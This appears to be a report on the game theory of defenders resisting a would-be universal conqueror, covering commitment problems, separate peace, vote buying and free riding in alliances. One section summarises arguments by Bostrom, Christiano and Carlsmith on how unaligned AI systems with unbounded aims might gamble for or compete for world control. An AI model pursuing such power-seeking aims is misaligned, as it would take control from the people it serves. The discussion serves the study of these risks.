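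Limited-aim defenders can still threaten to punish an attack, but they have to make the threat believable. Once they have won, more fighting weakens them and brings them no land they value. C also has reason to hold back because it may need the conqueror as a counterweight to A and B. But a conqueror with 40 units may attack again, which gives the defenders one good reason to keep fighting. Whether they do depends on how much they fear the next war compared with what they would lose by continuing this one.

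The same limits make each defender easier to coerce. Suppose the conqueror demands land from A, and A expects to fight alone if it refuses. With α at 2, A's 20 units give it about a 16% chance of beating the conqueror's 45. If A cares only about its slice, winning is worth 20 and fighting is worth about 3.3 on average. It would rather give up as much as 16.7 units than fight. If A were greedy, victory would also bring it the conqueror's 45 units, so fighting would be worth about 10.7. A greedy A would give up no more than 9.3 units. (These figures leave out the cost of the war, and the danger that the conqueror will come back and ask for more.)

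But the answer depends on whether a defender values keeping only part of its slice. If A cares about its independence and would regard any surrender of land as the end of it, keeping 15 units is worth nothing to A, and it would fight for a 16% chance of keeping all 20. Such an actor is very hard to coerce even though its aims are limited. Defenders that can accept a smaller slice are the most vulnerable to threats.

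The conqueror can't tempt A with part of B's land, but it can offer to leave A's own share alone. A later section discusses such deals.

### Humans, AI systems and the wish for more

Some writers on the long-term future have used the contrast between capped and linear value to compare human states with advanced AI systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a project that gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, would use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer everyone else.

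Part of Bostrom's explanation is that people and states benefit less and less from additional resources. A person will not usually stake all her money on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not usually risk its whole territory for a 10% chance of becoming ten times as large. An actor with linear values would be indifferent to these bets and would accept them at slightly better odds. Bostrom argued that an AI's preferences need not have diminishing returns, so an AI might accept gambles for world control that a human government would refuse.

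Bostrom gave other reasons for human restraint. Some people refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, and some stop looking for improvements once they have enough. A government also has to keep its own officials and soldiers on its side. These are tendencies, and he did not claim that every state has them or that every AI would lack them. His argument shows why past restraint by powerful states may be a poor guide to how an actor with unbounded aims would behave.

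A defender who doesn't want the whole world can fight as well as someone who does. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a world shared by humans and "unaligned" AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money or military power, so that its holders can decide later how to use it.

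If humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, the humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If each group copies the AI's methods and carries them out as well as the AI does, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so humans would keep 99% on average. By the same reasoning, A, B and C should together keep about 55% of their world if they can build armies, make plans and choose allies as well as the conqueror does.

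A gamble can hurt an actor with limited aims even if its average share stays the same. Suppose A copies the conqueror by bidding for the whole world with a 20% chance of success. It still holds 20 units on average, which would satisfy a linear actor. But A gains nothing from holding more than 20 units, so its payoff is 20 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and the bid is worth only 4 to it. A can therefore benefit from copying the conqueror's weapons factories and diplomacy, but not its gambles.

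Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and he discussed several ways it could fail. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected in the comments that humans may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano also thought people who care little about the long run might give unaligned AI systems a one-time advantage, without changing how the competition works after that. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. In this report's terms, a defender may have the same strategies available as the conqueror and still not use them, because it sees no reason to build up strength beyond what it seems to need today to keep its slice.

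### Values that leave nothing to bargain over

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for value systems that would give their holders an advantage even if everyone else could copy their strategies. His main example was a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake.

Carlsmith compared locusts with a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The maximiser doesn't want to waste resources it could turn into paperclips. If it and its rivals were all burning resources to settle the galaxies faster, they would all do better by agreeing to slow down. Locusts wouldn't benefit from such an agreement. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, because that is what they like best. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something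 else could keep up with them only by burning it too.

An arms race has the same structure. Two states that dislike paying for weapons can both gain from an arms-control treaty if each can trust the other to comply. Carlsmith's locusts enjoy building weapons, so they would gain nothing from one.

In the four-actor example from Niou and Ordeshook's theory, C's gift of 5 units works because the would-be conqueror values the land. An actor that values the fighting, or the speed of its expansion, would be harder to deal with because it might take the 5 units and attack anyway. The defenders would then have to be strong enough to stop it.

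Carlsmith listed other handicaps that good values might carry, and some of them resemble a limited-aim actor's attachment to its own share. People who want to protect frail human bodies have a weakness that an opponent without that concern lacks. People who refuse to lie or steal have fewer strategies. He thought the best futures would probably require constraining competition a good deal, at least from locust-like values, but the control needed to do so also frightened him because it could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

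He did not show that locust-like actors are likely to arise, and during questions he admitted that it was a little unfair to choose the most troublesome of all possible value systems. So the example shows that bargaining can't work with every possible conqueror, but not how often defenders would meet one of this kind.

In a reply published on the same page as Carlsmith's talk, a reader argues that the locusts may not matter much. The reader thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and estimates that doing nothing about locusts would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Distances in space are enormous, so an attacker would need far more resources to reach a settled system than its owner would need to defend it. But the most efficient structures in space might be large and easy to hit, so protecting them would take a lot of resources.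 The 80% is one person's guess, and Carlsmith had said in the talk that he was surprised by how confident people were about space warfare.

The point about defence also applies on Earth, and it favours actors with limited aims because they only need to defend. But a defensive advantage makes the coalition unnecessary only if it is large enough to protect the weakest member. Suppose each unit of strength counts m times when its owner fights at home. A, with 20 units, can hold off the conqueror's 45 alone if m is above 2.25. C, with 15, needs m to be above 3. If m is 2.5, A and B are safe at first, but the conqueror can take C. Adding C's 15 units gives the conqueror 60 against A's effective 50, so A is no longer safe alone.

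The same advantage protects the conqueror at home. If m is 2.5, its 45 units count for more than 112 there, so the defenders, with only 55, can't punish it for a failed attack. The conqueror can keep trying as long as it can bear the losses.

### Who would need to balance if everyone were satisfied?

The political scientist Randall Schweller thought that balance-of-power theories paid too little attention to what states want. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), he distinguished *status-quo states*, which value what they have more than what they covet, from *revisionist states*, for which the reverse is true. Limited-aim actors are extreme status-quo states because they covet nothing, and the would-be conqueror is an extreme revisionist state.

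In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Schweller argued, largely against Waltz and the scholars who followed him, that if states want only security, it is hard to see what makes them insecure. If the conqueror in the example is given a cap of 45, all four actors have everything they want, so nobody gains by attacking and nobody needs to balance. Waltz did allow for states that seek universal domination, but he did not use the difference between them and other states to explain why balances form.

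The usual defence of Waltz's approach relies on uncertainty. A sees a neighbour with 45 units and can't be sure the neighbour is satisfied. If A arms itself, the neighbour may become afraid and arm too, and both may end up less safe, although neither wanted anything from the other. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Schweller replied that A's fear makes sense only if some states are predators. If everyone knew that no state wanted more than it had, A would have no reason to fear a strong neighbour.

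This seems right, but even a small chance of meeting a conqueror may be enough to make states arm. Satisfied states can therefore fight each other when no conqueror exists, provided they believe there might be one.

Schweller also disagreed with Waltz about how states choose allies. Suppose there is a fifth actor, D, which has 10 units and wants only to keep them. The defenders have 55 and the conqueror has 45, so Waltz's rule that states join the weaker side would send D to the conqueror. On Schweller's view, D would consider what each side wants and should join the defenders, even though they are already stronger, because only the conqueror wants its land. If the defenders' aims really are limited, and D can tell that they are, their coalition can grow well beyond 55 without frightening anyone into opposing it.

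Schweller further divided states by how much they would sacrifice for their aims. "Lions" will sacrifice a great deal to defend what they have, while "lambs" will sacrifice little to defend it or to gain more. "Wolves" value what they covet far more than what they possess, and "jackals" are revisionists with smaller ambitions. Lions and lambs may be equally content with their own land, but lambs may not use their full strength to defend it. Three lambs with 55 units of strength between them can therefore lose to a wolf that has 45 and will use them all.

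## Can the conqueror buy off the defenders one at a time?

Even if its opponents are willing to fight, a conqueror can try to split them by offering one a *separate peace*, a deal in which that defender leaves the coalition in return for being left alone. Several of Napoleon's enemies made such deals, and so did kingdoms that Qin later conquered in ancient China. An actor that cares only about its own share should find the offer hard to resist, because it includes everything the actor wants.

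Suppose the conqueror, with 45 units, promises C, the weakest defender, that it can keep its 15 units if it stays neutral. If C instead fights beside A and B, they win by 55 to 45, but C loses 2 units in the war and ends with 13. C would therefore accept the offer if it believed the promise.

But A and B have only 40 units without C. The conqueror beats them and takes their land, which brings it to 85 units and leaves C with 15 and no allies. The conqueror values C's share as much as any other, so it attacks again, and C ends with nothing. If C works backwards from this last step, it sees that it will keep 13 units if it refuses the offer and end with 0 if it accepts, so it refuses.

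### Why the promise is hard to believe

A *commitment problem* exists when a deal fails because one side will later be able to break it and will want to. The American political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used this idea to explain why states fight even though war is destructive and some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. He compared them to two gunslingers in a place with no effective sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to kill the other by stealth, so neither can trust a truce. Meeting repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because the one who is killed can't retaliate later.

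The conqueror might keep its word to C to protect its reputation, but once A and B are gone, it has no one else left to make deals with and so loses no future bargains by cheating C. Nobody has to be deceived for this to happen. In Fearon's argument, two sides can know each other's aims and strength perfectly and still be unable to make a deal.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a general condition for such failures. Take a rising state and a declining one that divide some benefit in every period. Let M₁ be what the rising state could secure by fighting now, M₁′ what it could secure by fighting in the next period, and M₂ what the declining state could secure by fighting now. B is the value of everything they have to divide, now and later, and δ is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. Peaceful bargaining breaks down if

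δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side measures how fast power is shifting. The right side is what the two states would save between them by not fighting.

For example, suppose two patient states share 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of that. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war now and a 70% chance from next year on. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of holding the remaining 80 units, which is worth 56 a year on average. If it waits, the rising state could expect 56 a year from war and won't accept less, so the declining state will get at most 44. Even if the rising state hands over all 100 units this year, that won't make up for losing 12 in every later year, so the declining state fights. If the rising state's chances were going to reach only 50%, it could leave its rival 60 a year, and they would stay at peace.

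As Fearon stressed, the declining state in this example fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an attack. C is in a similar position. Once the conqueror held 85 units, it could demand most of C's land without ever marching in.

### How much could the conqueror be trusted to leave?

By Powell's reasoning, a state can credibly promise to leave another only what it couldn't profitably take by force. Suppose conquering C would cost the conqueror 3 units. With 85 units, the conqueror could attack and end with 97, so it would accept no less than 97 in a deal. C could then count on keeping only 3, far less than the 13 it gets by fighting alongside its allies. If conquering C would cost 14 units, C could count on keeping 14 and should accept the separate peace.

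Terrain can make a country harder to conquer. If each of C's units is worth four when defending at home, C can hold off the conqueror's 45 units today, but not the 85 it would have after A and B fell. C could easily overrate its mountains and make the wrong choice, because they have always been enough before.

C doesn't have to be able to win, either. If C could destroy 20 units of the conqueror's strength before it fell, the conqueror would do better to leave C alone and have 85 units than to attack and end with 80. The conqueror may also leave C alone because it needs C's cooperation. If it would lose 20 units without C's ships to help hold the land it took from A and B, it would have a reason to keep its word.

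C could also come out of the war stronger. Fearon pointed out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of the source of its new strength, and he interpreted the old European custom of "compensation" this way. If C's only protection is its own strength, it needs 35 of the 40 units that belong to A and B, which would leave it and the conqueror with 50 each. The conqueror would gain only 5 units from this deal. C would also have to occupy the land during the war, because a conqueror that already held 85 units would have no reason to hand over 35.

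A patient conqueror might instead ask for less at a time. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that is also a source of military strength. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, one state makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the other to accept, and the two never fight. Bargaining can break down when a particular piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. The model has no third state that might come to the victim's aid, but it suggests how an actor could lose much of its share without ever preferring war.

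In 1939 Finland refused a Soviet request for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press them for more. Fearon thought Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to do so might have contributed to the Winter War, which both sides clearly wished to avoid.

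C may also accept a promise that it expects the conqueror to break, if it cares enough about the years before that happens. Suppose C would permanently lose 2 of its 15 units in a war, and gives each year 10% less weight than the year before. It then prefers a separate peace if it expects to keep all 15 units for more than about 19 years before the conqueror attacks. If it would lose 10 units in the war, four years are enough. Some people who defend Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler have described it as a way to gain time. The case for delay is strongest when the ruler is short-sighted or expects a terrible war. It is also stronger when there are many defenders, because the conqueror will be busy with the others for longer.

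### When each defender expects the others to sign

So far C has assumed that A and B will fight. Now suppose the conqueror offers to leave each of the three defenders 3 units if that defender surrenders. Everyone believes the offer, because taking the last 3 units by force would use up as much as the conqueror would gain. If all three refuse, they win the war and keep 18, 18 and 13 units. If even one surrenders, the coalition is too weak to win, and those who fight lose everything.

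If C expects A and B to hold, it would get 13 by holding and 3 by signing, so it holds. If it expects either of them to sign, it would get 0 by holding and 3 by signing, so it signs. A and B are in the same position, so resistance and collapse are again both equilibria. Foresight doesn't settle which one will happen, because each defender is trying to predict the others while they are trying to predict it.

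C holds only if it thinks there is more than a 23% chance that both allies will hold. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must think each ally is about 48% likely to hold. In a coalition of ten such defenders, all of them necessary, C would have to think each of the other nine is at least 85% likely to hold.

Game theorists call this structure a *stag hunt*, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Fearon doubted that stag hunts explain many wars. He was discussing surprise attacks, where each side would strike only if it expected the other to, and he thought it farfetched that a few states would fail to coordinate when they could simply talk. Powell was also sceptical of explanations in which states are stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another, unless a theory explains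 how they got there.

Their doubts carry less weight here, for two reasons. Talk among the defenders isn't very informative, because a defender that has decided to sign may still urge the others to fight, to keep the conqueror busy. The conqueror also gains from the collapse, so it will work to bring it about.

### What it costs to split a coalition

Economists have studied in detail how to buy off a group one member at a time, mostly with companies and voters in mind. In Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999), a principal offers separate contracts to many agents, and each agent's payoff depends on what the others sign. An agent signs if signing leaves it at least as well off as being the only one to refuse. The principal therefore profits from anything that makes refusing less attractive.

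One of Segal's examples is a monopolist that pays customers to promise not to buy from a rival. Each customer who signs makes a rival less likely to find enough business to enter the market, which hurts the customers who haven't signed. Other examples are voters who sell their votes to someone with a harmful policy, and workers who agree not to join a union. In Segal's model, when signing hurts those who refuse, the party making the offers tends to sign up more people than would be best for the whole group.

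A separate peace also hurts the defenders who refuse it. If each of the three defenders expects the other two to sign, each expects to end up with nothing by refusing, so the conqueror can offer each just one unit. It then gets 52 of their 55 units without a battle.

This bargain relies on the defenders being pessimistic about each other. If they are confident in each other, the conqueror can use *divide-and-conquer offers*. It offers one defender terms so good that it should accept no matter what the others do. Knowing this, the next defender should accept a worse offer, and so on. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) analyses such offers for a large class of models.

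| Defender, in order of approach | What it gets by refusing | Lowest offer it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| C | 13, if A and B hold | just over 13 |
| A | 0, since C has signed | just over 0 |
| B | 0, since C and A have signed | just over 0 |

The conqueror needs only one defender to desert, and it starts with C because A and B would each want more than 18 units. The conqueror ends with almost 87 units. To break the coalition, it has to offer only enough to win over whichever necessary member would accept the least.

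The conqueror benefits from being able to offer different terms to different defenders. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens when that ability is removed. If the conqueror had to give everyone the terms that win over C, it would leave each defender more than 13 units and end with about 61. A rule that any concession to one ally goes to all of them would therefore make the coalition harder to split.

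The price can fall further. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that an outsider can sway a committee "at no cost" if it can reward decisive votes differently from others. The outsider promises each member a large reward for voting its way if that vote decides the outcome, and almost nothing otherwise. Each member then does better by voting that way, whatever the others do. When they all do so, no single vote is decisive, so the outsider never pays the large reward.

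The conqueror could copy this by promising C its whole slice if C is the only defender to sign, and 1 unit if others sign as well.

| What A and B do | C fights | C signs |
|---|---|---|
| Both fight | 13 | 15 |
| At least one signs | 0 | 1 |

In both rows, C does better by signing. Given the same promise, A and B would each get 20 instead of 18, or 1 instead of 0, by signing, so they sign too. All three surrender, and the conqueror leaves them 3 units in total.

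Because the defenders have limited aims, the conqueror can't offer A anything better than A's own 20 units. That offer is better than fighting only because A would suffer losses in a war. If A could resist without losses, it would have no reason to prefer the bribe as long as it trusted its allies.

Coordination doesn't always help the defenders either. In *Contracts and externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2006) ruled out coordination failures and assumed that an agent does better outside a contract when more of the others stay outside too. The principal still succeeds by offering good terms to some agents first and much worse terms to those it approaches later. Genicot and Ray also found that when the principal can return to the same agent, the agents can sometimes hold out for a while but must eventually give in.

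Coordination among voters raises the price of a vote. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* illustrates this with a buyer facing three committee members who coordinate on the equilibrium they like best. The buyer can no longer guarantee victory for free, but it can still do so by bribing all three. Bribing more members than it needs makes each one less likely to cast the deciding vote, and so less reluctant to sell it.

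These results rest on assumptions that may not hold for a conqueror. In Chan's model and Segal's main one, the agents see one another's offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium if the offers are secret and an agent that receives an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers. Generous terms for C frighten A only if A knows about them, so a conqueror has reason to publicise the first desertion.

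The models also assume that the principal can bind itself to its offers, which is the hardest assumption to carry over to states. If C alone signs, the conqueror will soon hold 85 units and can break its promise to leave C all 15. If conquering C would use up only 3 units, C can count on keeping only 3, and the top row of the table becomes 13 for fighting against 3 for signing. C then keeps fighting as long as it trusts its allies to do the same. The bottom row doesn't change, because a promise of 1 unit is believable. The commitment problem therefore protects the defenders from offers that reward signing alone, but they may still all sign if each fears that the others will.

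Defenders can try to prevent a panic by promising each other not to make a separate peace. Britain, France and Russia did this in September 1914. But Russia's new Bolshevik government made peace with Germany in March 1918.

### Do states join the stronger side?

The models show that small offers can split a coalition, but not how often states desert. The international relations scholar Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He concluded that states balance (ally against a threatening state) far more often than they bandwagon (ally with it), and that they balance against threats more than against strength alone. In his account, a state is threatening if it is strong, close by, well equipped to attack and apparently aggressive. He expected bandwagoning mainly from weak states that could find no allies.

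Schweller objected in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that Walt had defined bandwagoning too narrowly, as a state giving in to the country that threatened it. Schweller thought states more often join the stronger side for a share of the winnings, and such states may not be under threat at all. Italy, for example, entered the Second World War in June 1940, when France was already close to defeat.

Walt and Schweller disagree largely because Walt asked what threatened states do, while Schweller asked who joins the winning side. A limited-aim actor gains nothing from spoils, so Walt's question is closer to the one C faces. But Schweller's examples suggest that real coalitions face more than one greedy state. If a fifth actor with 10 units joined the conqueror for profit, the two sides would be equal at 55 units each.

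Walt's evidence is also less reassuring than it looks. No state in the Middle East could have conquered the whole region, and a threatened government could usually find a strong patron because the United States and the Soviet Union were both looking for allies there. Defenders against a would-be universal empire have no one outside the system to call on. A separate peace also fits neither of Walt's two categories, since a neutral C neither resists the conqueror nor joins it.

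Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) models three states. When one attacks another, the third can stay neutral, join the attacker or join the victim. The survivors then bargain over what they hold, and the stronger ones get more. Joining the stronger side improves the third state's chance of being among the winners, but leaves it facing a powerful partner afterwards. Joining the weaker side lowers that chance, but the partner it faces after a victory is less powerful.

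Powell found no general tendency for states to balance, or join the weaker side against the stronger. The third state tends to wait when combining armies adds little to their effectiveness, and to bandwagon, or join the stronger side, when it adds a lot. Balancing becomes more attractive when the stronger state is also much more willing to use force, because that makes it worse to be left with.

Limited aims should make balancing more attractive than it is in Powell's model, because C doesn't have to fear A and B after a victory. But C may still prefer to wait. In Polborn and Polborn's formula, the stronger side can lose, and α measures how much strength matters. If α is 1, C has a 55% chance of surviving whether it joins A and B or waits to see if they can win without it. Since joining has drawbacks, C waits.

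If α is 2 and C is certain that the conqueror will break its promise and attack it next, C has a 60% chance of survival if it joins A and B and a 46% chance if it waits. It joins if it would lose less than about 3.5 units in a victory. If C puts some trust in the promise, it may stay out. When the stronger side always wins and C would lose 2 units in the war, C needs to be about 87% sure that the conqueror will keep its promise before it stays out. When α is 2, 12% is enough, because A and B may well stop the conqueror without C's help.

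## Who pays for the resistance?

A defender may stay out of a war even if the conqueror has offered it nothing. When A and B have a fair chance of winning without C, C can keep its land while they bear the losses from fighting. Economists call this *free riding*.

The question of who pays arises because resistance is what economists call a public good. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives two marks of such a good: its providers can't stop others from benefiting, or an extra beneficiary costs them little or nothing. Resistance has at least the first mark. If A and B pay for the armies that defeat the conqueror, C's land is safe even if C sent no soldiers.

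### The trouble with spare strength

In the earlier example, the conqueror had 45 units and the defenders needed all three of their armies to win. Suppose the conqueror has only 35, while A has 25, B has 20 and C has 20. Any two defenders can now win together. As before, each defender that fights loses 2 units, and if the conqueror wins, it then takes everything.

| Who fights | Strength against 35 | A ends with | B ends with | C ends with |
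|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 65 | 23 | 18 | 18 |
| A and B | 45 | 23 | 18 | 20 |
| A and C | 45 | 23 | 20 | 18 |
| B and C | 40 | 25 | 18 | 18 |
| One or none | 25 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full coalition was an equilibrium against 45, because anyone who left would have caused its own defeat. It isn't an equilibrium against 35, because if any two of A, B and C fight, the third does better by staying home. Any two fighting while the third stays home is an equilibrium, and so is nobody fighting.

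Spare strength makes separate deals less dangerous, because the conqueror gains nothing by buying off C alone. But the defenders have to agree on which of them can stay out of the fight, and each would prefer to be the one.

If the defenders can't agree on who will fight, too few may do so. Suppose each defender loses 10 units by fighting, instead of 2, and decides without knowing what the others will do. In one equilibrium, A fights with probability 60%, and B and C with probability 75% each. Each defender then does equally well on average whether it fights or stays home (B averages 9 units either way), so none gains by changing its plan. Fewer than two of them fight about 21% of the time, and the conqueror then takes the whole world, although it is weaker than any two of them combined. When fighting uses up only 2 units, the same calculation puts the chance of this at under 1%.

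### Ten defenders and one conqueror

So far each defender has either fought or stayed out. In a long war it can also choose how hard to fight. Suppose there are ten defenders, each with a slice worth 1, and a conqueror that values the whole at 10. Let G be the defenders' total effort and x the conqueror's. The defenders win with probability G/(G + x). Otherwise, each loses its entire slice.

A little more effort by any defender raises this probability by x/(G + x)² per unit. A defender acting for itself weighs that gain, on a slice worth 1, against what the effort costs. Start with linear cost, where every unit of effort costs 1. The defenders stop adding effort when

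x/(G + x)² = 1.

The conqueror's effort raises its own chance by G/(G + x)² per unit, and its prize is 10, so it stops when

10G/(G + x)² = 1.

The two left sides are equal, so x = 10G, and the defenders win with probability G/(11G), or 1/11.

If the ten act as one, they count the benefit of each unit of effort to all ten slices. Their condition becomes 10x/(G + x)² = 1, which gives x = G and a probability of 1/2.

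Now suppose effort e costs e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. At effort e, the next unit costs e. Ten defenders who share the work equally each supply G/10. If they act separately, each stops when x/(G + x)² = G/10, and the conqueror stops when 10G/(G + x)² = x. Dividing the first condition by the second gives x² = G², so the defenders win with probability 1/2. If they act together, each stops when 10x/(G + x)² = G/10. Dividing this by the conqueror's condition gives G² = 10x², so G is about 3.16 times x and the defenders win with probability 3.16/4.16, or about 0.76.

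| Cost of effort | How the defenders decide | Defenders' total effort | Conqueror's effort | Chance that the defenders win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Separately | 0.08 | 0.83 | 9% |
| Linear | As one | 2.50 | 2.50 | 50% |
| Quadratic | Separately | 1.58 | 1.58 | 50% |
| Quadratic | As one | 4.27 | 1.35 | 76% |

With linear cost, ten separate defenders put in no more effort in total than one would alone. Each unit of effort costs the same whoever supplies it, so once one defender with a slice of 1 has no reason to add more, neither do the others. With quadratic cost, the defenders still ignore the benefit to each other, but each extra unit costs a defender more than the last, so ten defenders can supply the same total effort at a lower combined cost than one could. The conqueror has to supply all of its effort itself. In this example, the defenders' saving exactly makes up for their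 free riding.

### Do larger groups do worse?

The linear case fits Olson's claim in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had said something similar about tariffs. If a measure costs a thousand people one franc each and brings one man a thousand francs, he will work hard for it and they will resist weakly. A would-be conqueror facing many small defenders is in much the same position as that man.

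Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, were among those who thought close analysis refuted the claim. They pointed to jointness of supply, the extent to which a good can serve more people without costing more. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, then showed that it also matters how fast the cost of contributing rises. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, and each member decides alone how much to contribute. Smaller groups are sure to have an advantage only if cost is linear and members must divide the prize between them. If cost rises faster than quadratically, larger groups are more likely to win even when the whole prize must be divided.

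The ten defenders can illustrate this. Let effort e cost e^(1+k)/(1 + k), where k measures how steeply the cost of a further unit rises. Linear cost has k = 0 and quadratic cost has k = 1. If the same territory is split among n defenders who act separately, the conditions above give

x/G = n^((1−k)/(1+k)).

| k | Chance that 10 defenders win | Chance that 100 defenders win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 9% | 1% |
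| 0.5 | 32% | 18% |
| 1 (quadratic) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 (cubic) | 68% | 82% |

Splitting the defenders into smaller units helps the conqueror when k is below 1 and helps the defence when k is above 1. Esteban and Ray noted that rulers have long tried to "divide and conquer", which would make little sense if smaller groups were always more effective.

The cost curve for a war may depend on how a state raises its forces. Esteban and Ray argued that the cost of giving money is almost linear for anyone who can borrow freely at a fixed rate, while each extra hour of time is a greater sacrifice than the last, since there are only 24 hours in a day. By that reasoning, a rich state that hires foreign troops on credit has nearly linear costs, but a state that calls up its own farmers does not. Olson and Zeckhauser likewise thought that ground forces cost more per unit as a country calls up more of its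 people, though some weapons get cheaper when a country makes more of them.

The quadratic result also assumes that the conqueror's costs rise as steeply as those of a single small state, which favours the defenders. A conqueror as large as all ten defenders put together could spread the effort over ten provinces of its own. Its cost would then be x²/20, and the chance of a successful defence would fall from 50% to 24% if the defenders act separately, and from 76% to 50% if they act as one. An empire can order its provinces to contribute, so it avoids the defenders' problem of getting separate states to do so.

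### Large allies and small ones

Suppose the ten defenders no longer have equal slices. One has a slice worth 5.5, and the other nine have slices worth 0.5 each. With linear cost and no coordination, only the large defender makes any effort, because it keeps adding effort past the point where more would be worthwhile for the others. The defenders' chance of winning rises from 9% with equal slices to about 35%. But after subtracting the cost of its effort, the large defender expects to keep only about 13% of its slice's value, while the small ones expect to keep 35% of theirs.

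Olson and Zeckhauser found the same pattern in their own model, which has two allies called Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis values defence more because it has more to protect. Once Big Atlantis has bought as much as it wants, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought alone, so it buys nothing. The result is less extreme when they assume that a country grows more reluctant to buy defence as it gives up more of everything else. Big Atlantis still pays a larger share of the costs than it receives of the benefits, and the alliance as a whole buys too little defence.

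They tested this on NATO, the alliance the United States and its allies formed against the Soviet Union. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Britain 7.0%, while Belgium spent 3.7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. For 1960 the correlation was 0.635.

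This is modest evidence because it covers so few countries, and some of them had their own reasons to spend. Turkey bordered the Soviet Union and spent 5.8%. Portugal, which spent 7.7%, was fighting an independence movement in Angola. The United States had military commitments far outside Europe.

The pattern reversed for NATO's shared pipelines, depots and similar facilities, where smaller economies tended to pay more for their size. Members had negotiated fixed percentages for these costs, so each paid only part of any addition. Relative to national income, Norway's share was about seven times that of the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser took this as a sign that the cost-sharing rules caused the reversal, although they acknowledged that the facilities stood in continental Europe and became the property of the host countries.

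The ten equal defenders could use the same arrangement. If each agrees to pay a tenth of the cost of every unit of effort, whoever supplies it, a defender who adds a unit pays 0.1 instead of 1. Each then wants the total effort that a united coalition would choose, and with linear cost their chance of winning rises from 1/11 to 1/2. This works even if no defender cares about anyone else's slice, but they do have to agree on how to split the cost and then pay it.

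The large ally can't easily force the small ones to pay. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that if a country shares your enemy, its fall strengthens that enemy and leaves you worse off. A threat to expel it from the alliance or leave it undefended is therefore hard to believe.

*Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) models a challenger that faces a great power and any number of partners, none of which knows exactly how costly the others would find a war. When the great power expects to do better in a war, the challenger is less likely to attack, but the partners are more inclined to free ride. Free riding is thus partly a by-product of having a strong protector, and doesn't by itself show that an alliance is failing.

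### What makes allies pay more

Olson and Zeckhauser noted that allies contribute more than the basic theory implies in an all-out war, when a country may put everything it can spare into defence however much its allies provide. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American power grew. Would-be universal empires tend to cause such wars, so the NATO figures, which come from peacetime, may overstate how much defenders would free ride when resisting one.

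Allies also contribute more when their armies serve private purposes. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that some suspicion between allies can be useful, because a country that thinks it might one day fight its neighbour will keep a larger army, which the alliance can use in the meantime. Niou and Zeigler reached a similar result in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*. In their model, allies who distrust each other commit more resources to the war, free ride less and are more likely to win. The weaker allies also commit a higher proportion of their resources than the stronger ones, which is the opposite of what Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO.

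Limited aims remove much of this incentive. C doesn't want A's land and A doesn't want C's, so neither keeps a large army against the other. They also have no colonies to seize. Three contented neighbours can trust each other as allies, but they may be poorly armed against a conqueror that has strong reasons to build up its forces.

### Passing the buck or marching together

A state can free-ride on its allies only while they can hold out. Suppose the conqueror has 35 units and attacks A, which has 25. If A can last for a year, B and C have time to see how the war goes, and each can hope that the other will go to A's aid. If A would fall within a month, the conqueror would soon add A's units to its own and have 60 against their combined 40, so B and C have to help A at once.

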